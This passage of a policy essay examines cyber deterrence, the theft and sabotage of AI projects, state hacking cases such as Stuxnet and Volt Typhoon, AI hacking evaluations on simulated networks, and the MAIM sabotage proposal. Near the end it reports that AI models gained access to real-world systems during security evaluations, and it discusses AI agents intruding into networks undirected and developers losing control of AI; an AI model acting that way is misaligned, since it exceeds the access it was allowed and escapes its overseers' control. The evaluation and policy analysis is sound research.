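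States can avoid part of this problem by threatening something other than a cyberattack, since sanctions and air strikes still work when the target knows about them. Libicki also thinks a state's will to retaliate is less in doubt in cyberspace than it was in the nuclear standoff. But if a government has publicly promised to retaliate and then suffers an obvious attack from an unclear source, it must either respond and risk hitting the wrong country or do nothing and make its other threats less believable.

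Because cyber weapons are fragile, victims have one way to punish an attacker without identifying it. Nye points out that a victim can publish the attacker's code so that everyone can repair the flaw it exploits. This is a real loss for an attacker that paid a lot for a previously unknown flaw.

A state that wants to end its punishment once the adversary stops attacking has to be able to tell when the attacks have stopped. This would be fairly obvious with missiles, but it is harder to tell with cyberattacks, because independent hackers may join in and continue after both governments have stopped, and a quiet network may still contain hidden code. Retaliation also cannot disarm the attacker, because computers are cheap and hackers can work from almost anywhere.

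A pause in hacking can also be hard to interpret, because a state may stop either because it was deterred or because it already has what it wanted. Shortly before the American election of November 2016, the Obama administration reportedly used a hotline to warn Moscow about its hacking. The hacking seemed to slow down, and the administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that Russia had already achieved its main goals.

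### Denial, entanglement and norms

Libicki concludes that the United States should rely mainly on defence and try diplomacy, economic pressure and prosecution before retaliating in cyberspace. Nye accepts most of the difficulties with cyber deterrence but thinks that comparing it with nuclear deterrence makes it look less effective than it is. Nuclear deterrence has to prevent every attack, whereas deterring hackers is more like policing, which is useful even though some crime continues.

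Nye describes four ways to discourage cyberattacks: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Some scholars would count only the first two as deterrence, but he regards the disagreement as mostly a matter of definition.

Denial works without attribution, because a good defence stops an attacker whoever it is. It can also make attackers spend more time and money on each attempt. Nye compares basic security measures to vaccination because, if most organisations take them, amateurs and criminals find fewer easy targets and the government can concentrate on the most capable attackers. He still expects some attackers from the military or intelligence agencies of major powers to get through.

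Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker, because the two countries depend on each other. A Chinese attack that shut down the American power grid would damage an economy that China trades with heavily. Nye's evidence that governments think this way comes from finance. In 2009 the Chinese military wanted to sell off some of China's dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank objected that this would be expensive for China too, and the bank won. Entanglement does little to restrain North Korea, which trades with few countries. It can also backfire. When the United States cut off exports to Japan before Pearl Harbor, Japan's leaders feared slow economic strangulation more than a risky war.

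Norms deter attacks because breaking them harms the attacker's reputation, which requires at least some attribution. A ban on cyber weapons would be nearly impossible to check, because a weapon and a harmless program can differ by a single line of code. Nye therefore prefers rules about which targets states may attack. The United States has proposed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and in 2015 a United Nations group of government experts supported such limits. A state could try to extend such a rule to AI data centres, particularly if hospitals and power companies depended on them.

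Punishment and norms worked together in a case that resembles the theft of AI. The United States had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies. In 2014 it indicted five Chinese military officers, and in the summer of 2015 it signalled that sanctions might follow. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for economic gain, or knowingly help others do so. China had previously refused to treat commercial spying as separate from other spying. Nye thinks the threats changed China's stated policy and perhaps its behaviour, though he acknowledges some theft continued.

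The agreement would protect advanced AI only weakly. It covers theft for commercial advantage but not spying for national security, which the United States openly does. A model that can run a call centre and also find flaws in military software has both commercial and military value, so a government that stole it could say it did so for national security. The United States would find it hard to object if it had followed the CNAS advice to prepare to steal China's AGI.

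### The case for constant contact

In *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses and Richard Harknett of the University of Cincinnati argue that deterrence is the wrong model for most of what states do in cyberspace. Deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, but rival states are in "constant contact" because networks always connect them and new security flaws keep appearing. Each intrusion may be too minor to justify serious retaliation, so threats to retaliate are hard to believe. Over the years, though, many small thefts can add up to a shift in power. A state that acts only after an attack gives its opponents the initiative.

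Fischerkeller and Harknett favour an alternative that became known as persistent engagement. A state that follows it keeps its hackers continually active rather than in reserve. They find and disrupt opponents' tools and servers, and find flaws in their own state's systems before anyone else does. Opponents then have to spend more time on defence. Through repeated encounters, each side may also learn what the other will tolerate. Fischerkeller and Harknett still rely on deterrence for cyberattacks that would do as much harm as an armed attack. US Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement in 2018.

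Harknett and Nye (2017) continued the argument in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as Nye's article. The Pentagon had reported more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day, so deterrence has clearly failed if its aim is to prevent them all. By the standard Nye applies to crime, deterrence may still do some good, and the 2015 agreement is his best evidence that threats can influence behaviour well below the level of war.

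The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* treats the two approaches as compatible, since disrupting adversaries also makes their operations more expensive. This seems right but incomplete. An attacker that keeps losing its servers has to spend more on each attempt and succeeds less often, which amounts to deterrence by denial. But persistent engagement requires a state to spend a lot of time inside other countries' networks, where its hackers can easily appear to be preparing an attack. Relying on better defences at home does not cause that alarm.

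Both sides of this debate can accept a line that Nye quotes from the political scientist Jon Lindsay: "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". The evidence that deterrence works where it is needed most is weaker than it looks. Major powers have not crippled one another's infrastructure with cyberattacks, but Libicki observed in 2009 that the lack of serious attacks might have nothing to do with fear of retaliation. States may have lacked the ability to carry them out or a good enough reason to do so.

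Under Lindsay's distinction, stealing AI models is the kind of operation that deterrence usually fails to prevent. Whether persistent engagement could do better depends on how fast AI is advancing and how much a thief gains from one theft. At present, a stolen model falls behind the best ones within months, so a thief that wants to keep up has to steal repeatedly, and each attempt gives the defender another chance to disrupt the thief's operations. If AI became able to improve itself quickly, a single theft could give the thief most of what it needed, and disrupting the thief's servers afterwards would be too late.

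### What the United States says it will do

American policy has moved from defence towards attack. In 2011 the White House reserved the right to respond to cyberattacks with "all necessary means", including military force, but the Pentagon's strategy that year relied mainly on defence, partly because attackers were hard to identify. The Pentagon gave retaliation more weight in 2015. In its *National Cyber Strategy* (2018), the White House promised to "deter and, if necessary, punish" malicious use of cyber tools.

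The White House published the latest national strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, on 6 March 2026. The strategy commits the government to using its full range of defensive and offensive cyber operations, and states, "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm." The government intends to defeat hostile hackers before they get into American networks and to erode their capabilities. This is closer to persistent engagement than to classical deterrence, and CPO Magazine sees similarities to the "defend forward" policy of Trump's first term. The word "deter" appears only once in the strategy, in a sentence about using AI to defend federal networks.

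The strategy also credits American hackers with helping in the attack on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Showing a cyber weapon ruins it, but advertising past operations partly avoids this problem, because adversaries learn that American hackers are capable without learning which flaws they would use next.

An adversary cannot learn from the strategy which acts would bring which response. The text does not name China or Russia, and a news report on its release, *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026), found little detail on how the administration would deter them. There are also doubts about the defensive side. *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026) points to deep cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian agency for cyber defense.

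The administration also wants to give private companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. This could add to the government's resources, but it would make American signals harder to interpret. Beijing would have to work out whether a company or the government was behind an intrusion, and Washington would find it harder to show that it had ordered a halt to intrusions.

The White House promises to secure the data, infrastructure (including data centres) and models behind American leadership in AI, but it does not threaten any particular consequence for a state that steals or attacks them.

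### Guarding AI against theft and attack

Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues sets out three approaches a country can take to discourage attacks on its AI: protect and pre-empt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward. He focuses mainly on preventive attacks meant to halt or slow a country's progress in AI. The approaches also apply to theft, but some work less well against it.

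Protection is deterrence by denial. Mueller adds that an attempt must be expensive as well as unlikely to succeed, which matters a great deal in cyberspace. Suppose a set of model weights is worth 100 to a thief and good security cuts the thief's chance of success to 1%. An attempt is then worth 1 on average, so a thief that can make one for 0.5 will still try. If it makes a hundred independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Strong security is still worth having, but it deters only if it also makes each attempt slow or costly, or if the thief expects to be punished for failed attempts.

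Pre-emption means weakening an attacker's capabilities before the attacker can use them. It follows the same logic as persistent engagement. Mueller warns that pre-emption between the United States and China could start a major war, especially if it involved physical force.

Threats of retaliation are most believable against the most violent attacks. No country could bomb American data centres anonymously, and crippling an industry of that size would take more than a few small strikes. Mueller therefore expects America's nuclear and conventional forces to do much to deter such an attack, and says much the same of China's. Below some uncertain threshold, an attacker could act with little fear of nuclear retaliation. An attacker that expects to stay hidden may not fear any retaliation.

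Mueller takes some comfort in the fact that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. This applies fairly well to sabotage, because people notice when a data centre stops working. It applies poorly to theft, because someone who copies a model's weights may leave no visible damage and still obtain the product of billions of dollars of research.

Reassurance discourages an attack by improving what a state expects if it holds back. A state that expects to lose everything by waiting may find even a dangerous attack reasonable. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel as Japan's leaders did in 1941. The United States could reassure them with joint projects, more openness about its own work or a share of the technology. But sharing technology may help a rival attack, and a country cannot fully protect its data centres if it leaves them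 exposed to show good faith. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in improving attribution and recovery, which make a country safer without threatening anyone.

Beijing may not want to stop American AI at all. Mueller suggests that it might let American companies do the pioneering work, copy the results and count on putting them to use more effectively. A government with that plan has good reason to steal from American laboratories but little reason to sabotage them, since it needs them to keep running. If the United States made theft nearly impossible, a rival would have less to lose by sabotaging the laboratories. Better security is probably still worth it, but this risk strengthens the case for also offering the rival some reassurance.

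Gekker and colleagues want the US government to turn these ideas into a national AI deterrence strategy. They consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, and the resulting table of priorities ranks this strategy first in importance, although a heading elsewhere in the paper labels it tenth. It is not on the list of the ten most cost-effective priorities.

The proposed strategy would have two parts. A detailed, largely classified document would guide officials in responding to theft of model weights, sabotage, attacks on suppliers and coercion of staff. A short public statement, deliberately less specific, would warn adversaries that such acts have consequences. Gekker and colleagues mention sanctions and diplomatic measures as possible responses. They argue that foreign governments may now expect to get away with attacking American AI, because private companies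 own most of it and Washington has never made clear how it would respond. No government office is responsible for writing such a strategy.

They do not expect deterrence to stop every attack, but say that even partial success would be worthwhile. They also see a risk in announcing that certain AI systems are vital to the nation, since adversaries would learn what to target. This risk seems small for the leading laboratories, which are already well known, but it would be greater for a little-known supplier whose loss could halt a whole project.

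Private ownership makes deterrence harder because the government cannot punish a theft it never hears about, and Libicki reported that companies were often reluctant to admit that hackers had got in. He also feared that a policy of retaliation could give companies less reason to pay for security, since the owners of damaged infrastructure may escape liability to their customers if the government treats cyberattacks as acts of war. Gekker and colleagues accept that a deterrence strategy would have to define what companies must do as well as what the government will do for them. A duty to report suspected thefts of model weights quickly would be a sensible condition for any promise of government protection.

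## What state cyber operations have achieved and how AI is changing them

If Libicki and Nye are right about cyber deterrence, states should find hacking more useful for spying and quiet sabotage than for making threats. The public record mostly fits this prediction, but it is incomplete because governments conceal their operations and victims conceal their losses. Nearly all of it also dates from before AI could do much of a hacker's work.

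### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, was malware that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. The United States and Israel developed it to slow a nuclear programme that Washington feared would lead to weapons. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), Israel was pressing for an air strike on Natanz, and the Bush administration did not want to support one or to rely on negotiations that might fail. A cyber operation gave the administration another option, so Stuxnet had to reassure Israel as well as damage centrifuges.

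Stuxnet ran centrifuges at damaging speeds while operators in the control room saw normal readings, and the plant's managers blamed human error. The operation took years of planning and simulation. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, point out that if Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's designers knew things about its equipment that international nuclear inspectors did not.

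Albright and colleagues estimated from the inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, or 11% to 12% of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Obama administration sped up cyberattacks on Iran after Stuxnet disclosure* compares nearly the same number with the 5,000 centrifuges then processing uranium, which makes the share about 20%. Stuxnet may not have caused all of this damage, because centrifuges of this type normally broke at rates of up to 10% a year, but Iran lost roughly a normal year's worth in a few months. Albright and colleagues also could not confirm that Natanz used the components the malware targeted, although settings in the code closely matched the Iranian machines.

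Estimates of the delay vary more than estimates of the damage. Internal Obama administration estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, according to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a 2012 New York Times report carried by the Atlantic Council. Some experts inside and outside the government doubted this, according to the same report, because Iranian enrichment had steadily recovered. Albright and colleagues found that Iran produced enriched uranium faster during the months when the centrifuges were failing. But its output was still far below what the machines were designed to produce, so Iran might have produced more without the sabotage.

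The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Stuxnet therefore did not stop the programme, but these figures do not show how large the stockpile would have been without the attack. Cato quotes Jon Lindsay's judgement that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down". In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of damage inconclusive and suggests that the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance. The public evidence fits a delay of some months better than a two-year delay, and the officials who gave the longer estimate had reason to judge their own operation favourably.

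Stuxnet is also weak evidence about whether threats work, because its makers hid it and attached no demand to it. Iran did not agree to freeze parts of its nuclear programme until November 2013, after years of sanctions. Before then, as Aanonsen recounts, it reportedly made its own offensive cyber forces a priority, and in 2012 it used malware that wiped data, but it did not start a war over the sabotage at Natanz. Lindsay concludes from the case that cyber weapons slightly strengthen those who are already strong, and that they are most attractive when deterrence is intact, since a victim that fears a bigger war will put up with some sabotage. The United States could count on that fear in Iran, but less so in China, which can do far more damage in return.

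In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz. American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years, so it can be hard to tell how far even a bombing has set back a large technical programme.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state hacking group. Microsoft exposed it in May 2023 after finding intrusions into infrastructure in the United States, including Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. Many of these networks held little that a spy would want, and the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis or war. No one has publicly reported that the group has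 damaged anything.

Analysts infer two purposes: to slow American forces on their way to the Pacific by disrupting power, ports or communications, and to deter the United States from intervening, most obviously over Taiwan. In their 2024 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies mentioned both and expected China to consider such attacks if it thought a major conflict was imminent, partly to cause public panic and hamper decisions in Washington.

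The hackers' extensive efforts to stay hidden count against the deterrent reading, because secret access cannot deter anyone. Secrecy makes more sense if China meant to use the access in a war. Once the United States had found the hackers, however, Beijing could use the discovery as a warning to Washington. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks about the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that the Americans present took the remarks as an admission connected to US support for Taiwan. China publicly denies any involvement.

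American officials have since removed some of the group's access. In December 2023 the FBI got a court's permission to delete malware from hundreds of privately owned routers that the group was using to hide its traffic. A National Security Agency official said in July 2025 that the campaign had failed, because the hackers had wanted to stay in the networks unnoticed and had not managed to. But in early 2026 the security company Dragos reported that the group was still getting into American utilities. Both can be right, since a group that has lost its secrecy and much of its access can still find new ways in.

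Exposure and public accusation have therefore not deterred China from intruding. Hostile states also target Britain. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed states were behind about 75% of them. These figures cover intrusions of all kinds, so they do not show whether fear of retaliation keeps states from causing blackouts.

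### Counting and simulating cyber conflict

Famous cases are a bad guide to what usually happens, so the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness searched public sources for cyber operations that rival states carried out against each other from 2001 to 2011. They covered 126 pairs of states that other scholars had already classed as rivals, and found operations in only 20 of them. They counted 110 incidents, which they grouped into 45 disputes, and rated most of them as minor. In later work with Benjamin Jensen, they extended the data to 192 operations between 2000 and 2014 and checked whether the target changed its behaviour in the way the attacker wanted. The target did so in about one case in twenty, usually when the attacker was also applying other kinds of pressure.

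This is good evidence that ordinary hacking seldom starts wars or wins concessions, but weaker evidence about rare, severe attacks. Even if none of the 110 incidents had provoked a military response, the true risk could be nearly 3% per incident, and that assumes future incidents will be as mild as past ones. The dataset also leaves out secret operations. More importantly for deterrence, it cannot include threats that worked, because a state that gives up an attack for fear of the response leaves no incident to record.

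Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, has a possible explanation for these modest results. As Aanonsen summarises it, hackers want speed, intensity and control, but improving one tends to weaken the other two. Cyber operations therefore tend to be "too slow, too low in intensity, or too unreliable" to be of much strategic use. Maschmeyer later added secrecy as a fourth quality that conflicts with the others. Russia's attacks on Ukraine fit this pattern. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to around 230,000 people, but the attack took months to prepare and the power was back within hours. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did much more damage, about $10 billion by an American government estimate, but it spread far beyond Ukraine and even hit companies in Russia.

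Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, accepts that the trade-off is real but thinks Maschmeyer concludes too much from it. He argues that a campaign can hit many systems at once and that repeated small operations can add up. Cyber operations may also look weak because states have not yet "been willing to play for higher stakes". In an AGI race, the stakes would be very high for a government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance, so it might not show the same restraint. It would still face the technical trade-off unless better tools weakened it.

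In a study published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans descriptions of hypothetical cyber, conventional or nuclear attacks on the United States. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for the cyberattacks, even when they judged the damage to be comparable. Kreps and Schneider call this difference a firebreak, after the cleared strips that stop forest fires from spreading.

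A firebreak makes escalation less likely, but it also makes threats to answer hacking with bombs less credible. The experiment isolates the effect of the means of attack because the researchers kept the rest of the story the same. But the respondents were members of the public reacting to a few paragraphs. A president with secret intelligence and frightened advisers might retaliate anyway, and public opinion could change quickly after a cyberattack that killed people.

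Wargames come closer to how governments decide, because players have to argue with one another. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran the same game over several years with about 580 players, many of them with experience in government, the military or industry. Each team led a fictional nuclear-armed country in a crisis. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret way to disrupt the enemy's nuclear command systems, and whether it knew of a similar weakness in its own. Teams with this cyber weapon tended to use it, despite the risk of making the enemy fear for its nuclear forces. Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not generally rush to use nuclear weapons first.

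The researchers ran many games and changed one condition at a time, so they could say more about causes than a single exercise would allow. But the players faced no real danger, and a game of a few hours leaves out months of mounting suspicion. The result about temptation is the more worrying one for an AGI race. A government that has secretly broken into a rival's most important systems may struggle not to use that access in a crisis, even if it broke in only as a precaution.

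Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis describe conditions in which hacking could calm a crisis by letting a government act without using military force. Aanonsen is sceptical of how such ideas took hold after Stuxnet, when scholars and officials came to treat cyber operations as a useful step between diplomacy and war, and states then invested in them on that assumption. The favourable reading of Stuxnet as a substitute for bombing is right only if Israel would otherwise have attacked, and outsiders do not know whether it would have.

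### What AI can do in a simulated network

All of this evidence comes from a period when skilled people planned and carried out the operations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much of that work AI models can do without help, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

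AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers of The Last Ones had deliberately left a route open, but Zero Energy had no such route and followed many standard security practices. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed.

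| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can be 95% confident that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

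Those conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for and responding to intruders. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search through but also fewer ways in.

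The tests therefore show that models can find their own way through a reasonably secure network, but not that they could stay hidden in a defended one or do lasting damage to it. Thesis9 reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The results also support OpenAI's decision to place both models at its "Critical" level for hacking, which covers models that can, among other things, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

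The security company Irregular, which tests models on real software and hardware, also found rapid progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category. AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, tasks would become almost three times as long at the earlier rate and almost six times as long at the revised one. Newer models have since exceeded the revised projection too.

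### What attackers are doing with AI

Real attacks have so far been less impressive than the tests. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers combine cheap open models, or access bought from illicit resellers, with software that security testers designed to check defences (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resulting agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, were easy to detect, and could do nothing beyond a typical attacker's abilities. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

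A week later, in response to the Zero Energy results, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The tone changed because in November the NCSC was describing what criminals and others were doing with easily available tools, and in December it was responding to what the best models can do with their safeguards off. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, anyone could have something like GPT-6 Astra's abilities by mid-2027. But AISI warned earlier in the year that its estimates of the lag could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

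Major powers may not have to wait for open models, because a government can work with its own country's laboratories. Its hackers also already have the training and intelligence that a criminal with a cheap agent lacks. The NCSC's account includes no novel attacks, which is somewhat reassuring for ordinary businesses but gives little evidence of what a state could do, since well-run state operations are the least likely to appear in incident reports.

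### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argues that AI will help attackers more in the near term, for reasons set out in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's software either gets in or does not, and AI agents do well at tasks with such a clear test of success. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders often cannot tell whether a measure has worked, and because they work on systems in use, a mistaken repair can shut down the business they are trying to protect. For these reasons, a person still has to approve many defensive actions, which slows the response.

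Defenders have advantages too. They can examine their own code and networks without breaking in, and a software maker that finds a flaw can fix it for all its customers. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform both attack and defence within months. Martin notes that software makers then issued fixes at record rates, and by September there had been no comparable rise in attacks. The increase the NCSC reported in November weakens this point, but most of those attacks succeeded against organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

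Automated repair already works well in controlled settings. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix flaws in widely used software. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a fix still doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs it.

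Installing fixes is slow in infrastructure. Operators of power grids and water systems keep equipment for decades and can't easily stop it for an update, and some of it no longer gets updates. If an operator takes 60 days to install a fix and attackers need 30 days after its release to exploit the flaw, the operator is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 59 days, and writing the fix faster doesn't shorten it. The NCSC had already forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed fixes. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and blamed years of "tech on the cheap".

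The advantage therefore probably depends on the target. A leading AI company controls most of its own software, can update it quickly and has the best models to search it for flaws. A small water company has none of these advantages, and neither do many of the AI company's suppliers, although AI companies can give other defenders early access to new models. An attacker facing a well-protected laboratory may turn to its electricity supplier instead. Britain is developing a system called Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon says organisations cannot yet rely on autonomous defence and should keep improving their security by ordinary means.

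### How cheaper attacks affect deterrence

Cheap AI hacking weakens one of the main obstacles to believable cyber threats. States hide their cyber weapons because a target that learns of the flaws they exploit will fix them. If AI can find new flaws in days for a few hundred dollars, a state loses less by revealing one and could demonstrate its abilities more freely. It might also need less preparation in peacetime. But the target can use AI to search for the same flaws, so access that a state has set up in advance for a crisis may not last as long. A state that expects to lose its access soon has more reason to use it early, which is dangerous in a crisis.

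AI should speed up theft and the disruption of standard computer systems more than precise physical sabotage. The Zero Energy models needed less than two days, but they attacked an ordinary office network and started with a foothold. Stuxnet's makers had to learn how particular centrifuges behaved and rehearse the attack. An AI model can speed up the programming for such an attack, but someone still has to obtain the intelligence and test the effect on real equipment.

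Defenders also find it harder to achieve denial by making attacks expensive. At $168 an attempt, an attacker with a 1% chance of success would spend about $17,000 on model usage per success, a trivial sum for a state that wants the weights of a leading model. Defenders have to rely instead on blocking attempts and detecting the failed ones. Today's AI agents generate a lot of detectable activity, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier.

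AI could make cyberattacks harder to attribute. Martin reports an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same AI hacking tool, which reportedly also played a part in an October attack on the European Commission. When attackers all use the same tools and models, investigators can infer less from an attack's style about who was behind it. They can still use other evidence, such as intercepted communications and payments, so a government with good spies would lose less of its ability to identify attackers than a private company would.

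The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile states faster and more efficient without changing their goals. However, AI agents may also do things that no state wants. Martin notes that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gained access to real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly using basic methods. In Maschmeyer's terms, AI has improved the speed of cyber operations more clearly than operators' control over them. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese laboratory's network without being directed to do so during a crisis, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that the intrusion was unintended.

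## Disabling a rival's AI project by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the others through AI. They would use hacking, which states have so far used mostly to spy on rivals or disrupt their services, with missile strikes as a backup. The paper's larger plan also includes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small rogue states, and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

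### From shared fear to a standoff

The argument starts from what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a country could fit a decade of AI development into a year and might reach superintelligence.

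Other countries would have reason to fear a project to build superintelligence whether or not its developers stayed in control. If they kept control, their government could gain a decisive strategic advantage, for example by locating the submarines and missile launchers that its rivals rely on for nuclear deterrence. If they lost control, the AI would endanger everyone, including the developers' own country. Hendrycks and colleagues think automating AI research at full speed would probably lead to loss of control. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not be enough to reassure other countries, because even a sincere government could lose control of it by accident.

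Rivals can also sabotage frontier AI projects, since these depend on a few enormous data centres and on companies with weak security. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a government planning a bid for dominance must expect someone to disable the project before it succeeds, and so will not make the bid. The standoff can hold without a treaty as long as countries share an understanding of the situation, and it gets stronger as more countries join in. If four rivals each had an independent 50% chance of disabling a project, it would have only about a 6% chance of surviving.

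The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, wants an international halt to frontier AI development. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) agrees that states will respond if a rival is building superintelligence, but doubts that they could see the danger in time or that sabotage would do enough damage.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues set out an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses from mild and covert to severe and open.

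| Step | What the state does | What the developer would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on the developer's staff, messages and buildings | Nothing, if the spies are competent |
| Covert sabotage | Makes training go badly or chips fail more often | Poor results that might be bad luck |
| Open cyberattack | Disables a data centre or its power supply by hacking | An obvious attack, perhaps from an unknown source |
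| Physical strike | Destroys data centres or their power plants | An open attack by another state |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many sites, or threatens targets unrelated to AI | A military crisis |

The milder steps give the developer a chance to back down. If both sides know the escalation ladder in advance, they are also less likely to mistake an attack on one data centre for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and want states to prepare more cyberattacks so they do not have to resort to missiles. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet. Training runs often go wrong by accident, so sabotage could pass for an ordinary failure.

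The proposed ladder oddly places the theft of model weights alongside covert sabotage, even though theft does not slow the victim down and may help the thief catch up. The top step, threatening a country's other assets, is a form of punishment, whereas wrecking an AI project is mainly denial. Such threats are also much more likely to lead to a wider conflict.

### Acting before the harm

Despite the similar name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, which relies on retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts before a rival has harmed it, because it might be unable to respond once the rival has superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety stress this difference in AI Frontiers, where they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* is less consistent, since its abstract refers to "preventive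 sabotage" and its conclusion to a "retaliatory response".

Strategists usually call an attack preemptive if it is meant to stop an imminent one, and preventive if it is meant to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. Sabotaging a project that might produce superintelligence in a year would normally count as preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemptive because they regard the project itself as an imminent threat.

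They use the point about timing to answer Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. A state that acts first does not have to work out who attacked it, because no attack has happened. The developer does not need to know who the saboteur is either, because it has a reason not to start if it expects its project to fail.

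This holds for denial, which does not depend on attribution. But the developer must know that sabotage is happening, or it may blame a failed training run on bad luck and try again. Attribution also matters if states use the milder steps as warnings, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. A government that does not know who sent a warning cannot easily negotiate over it and may retaliate against the wrong country.

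### What exists and what states should build

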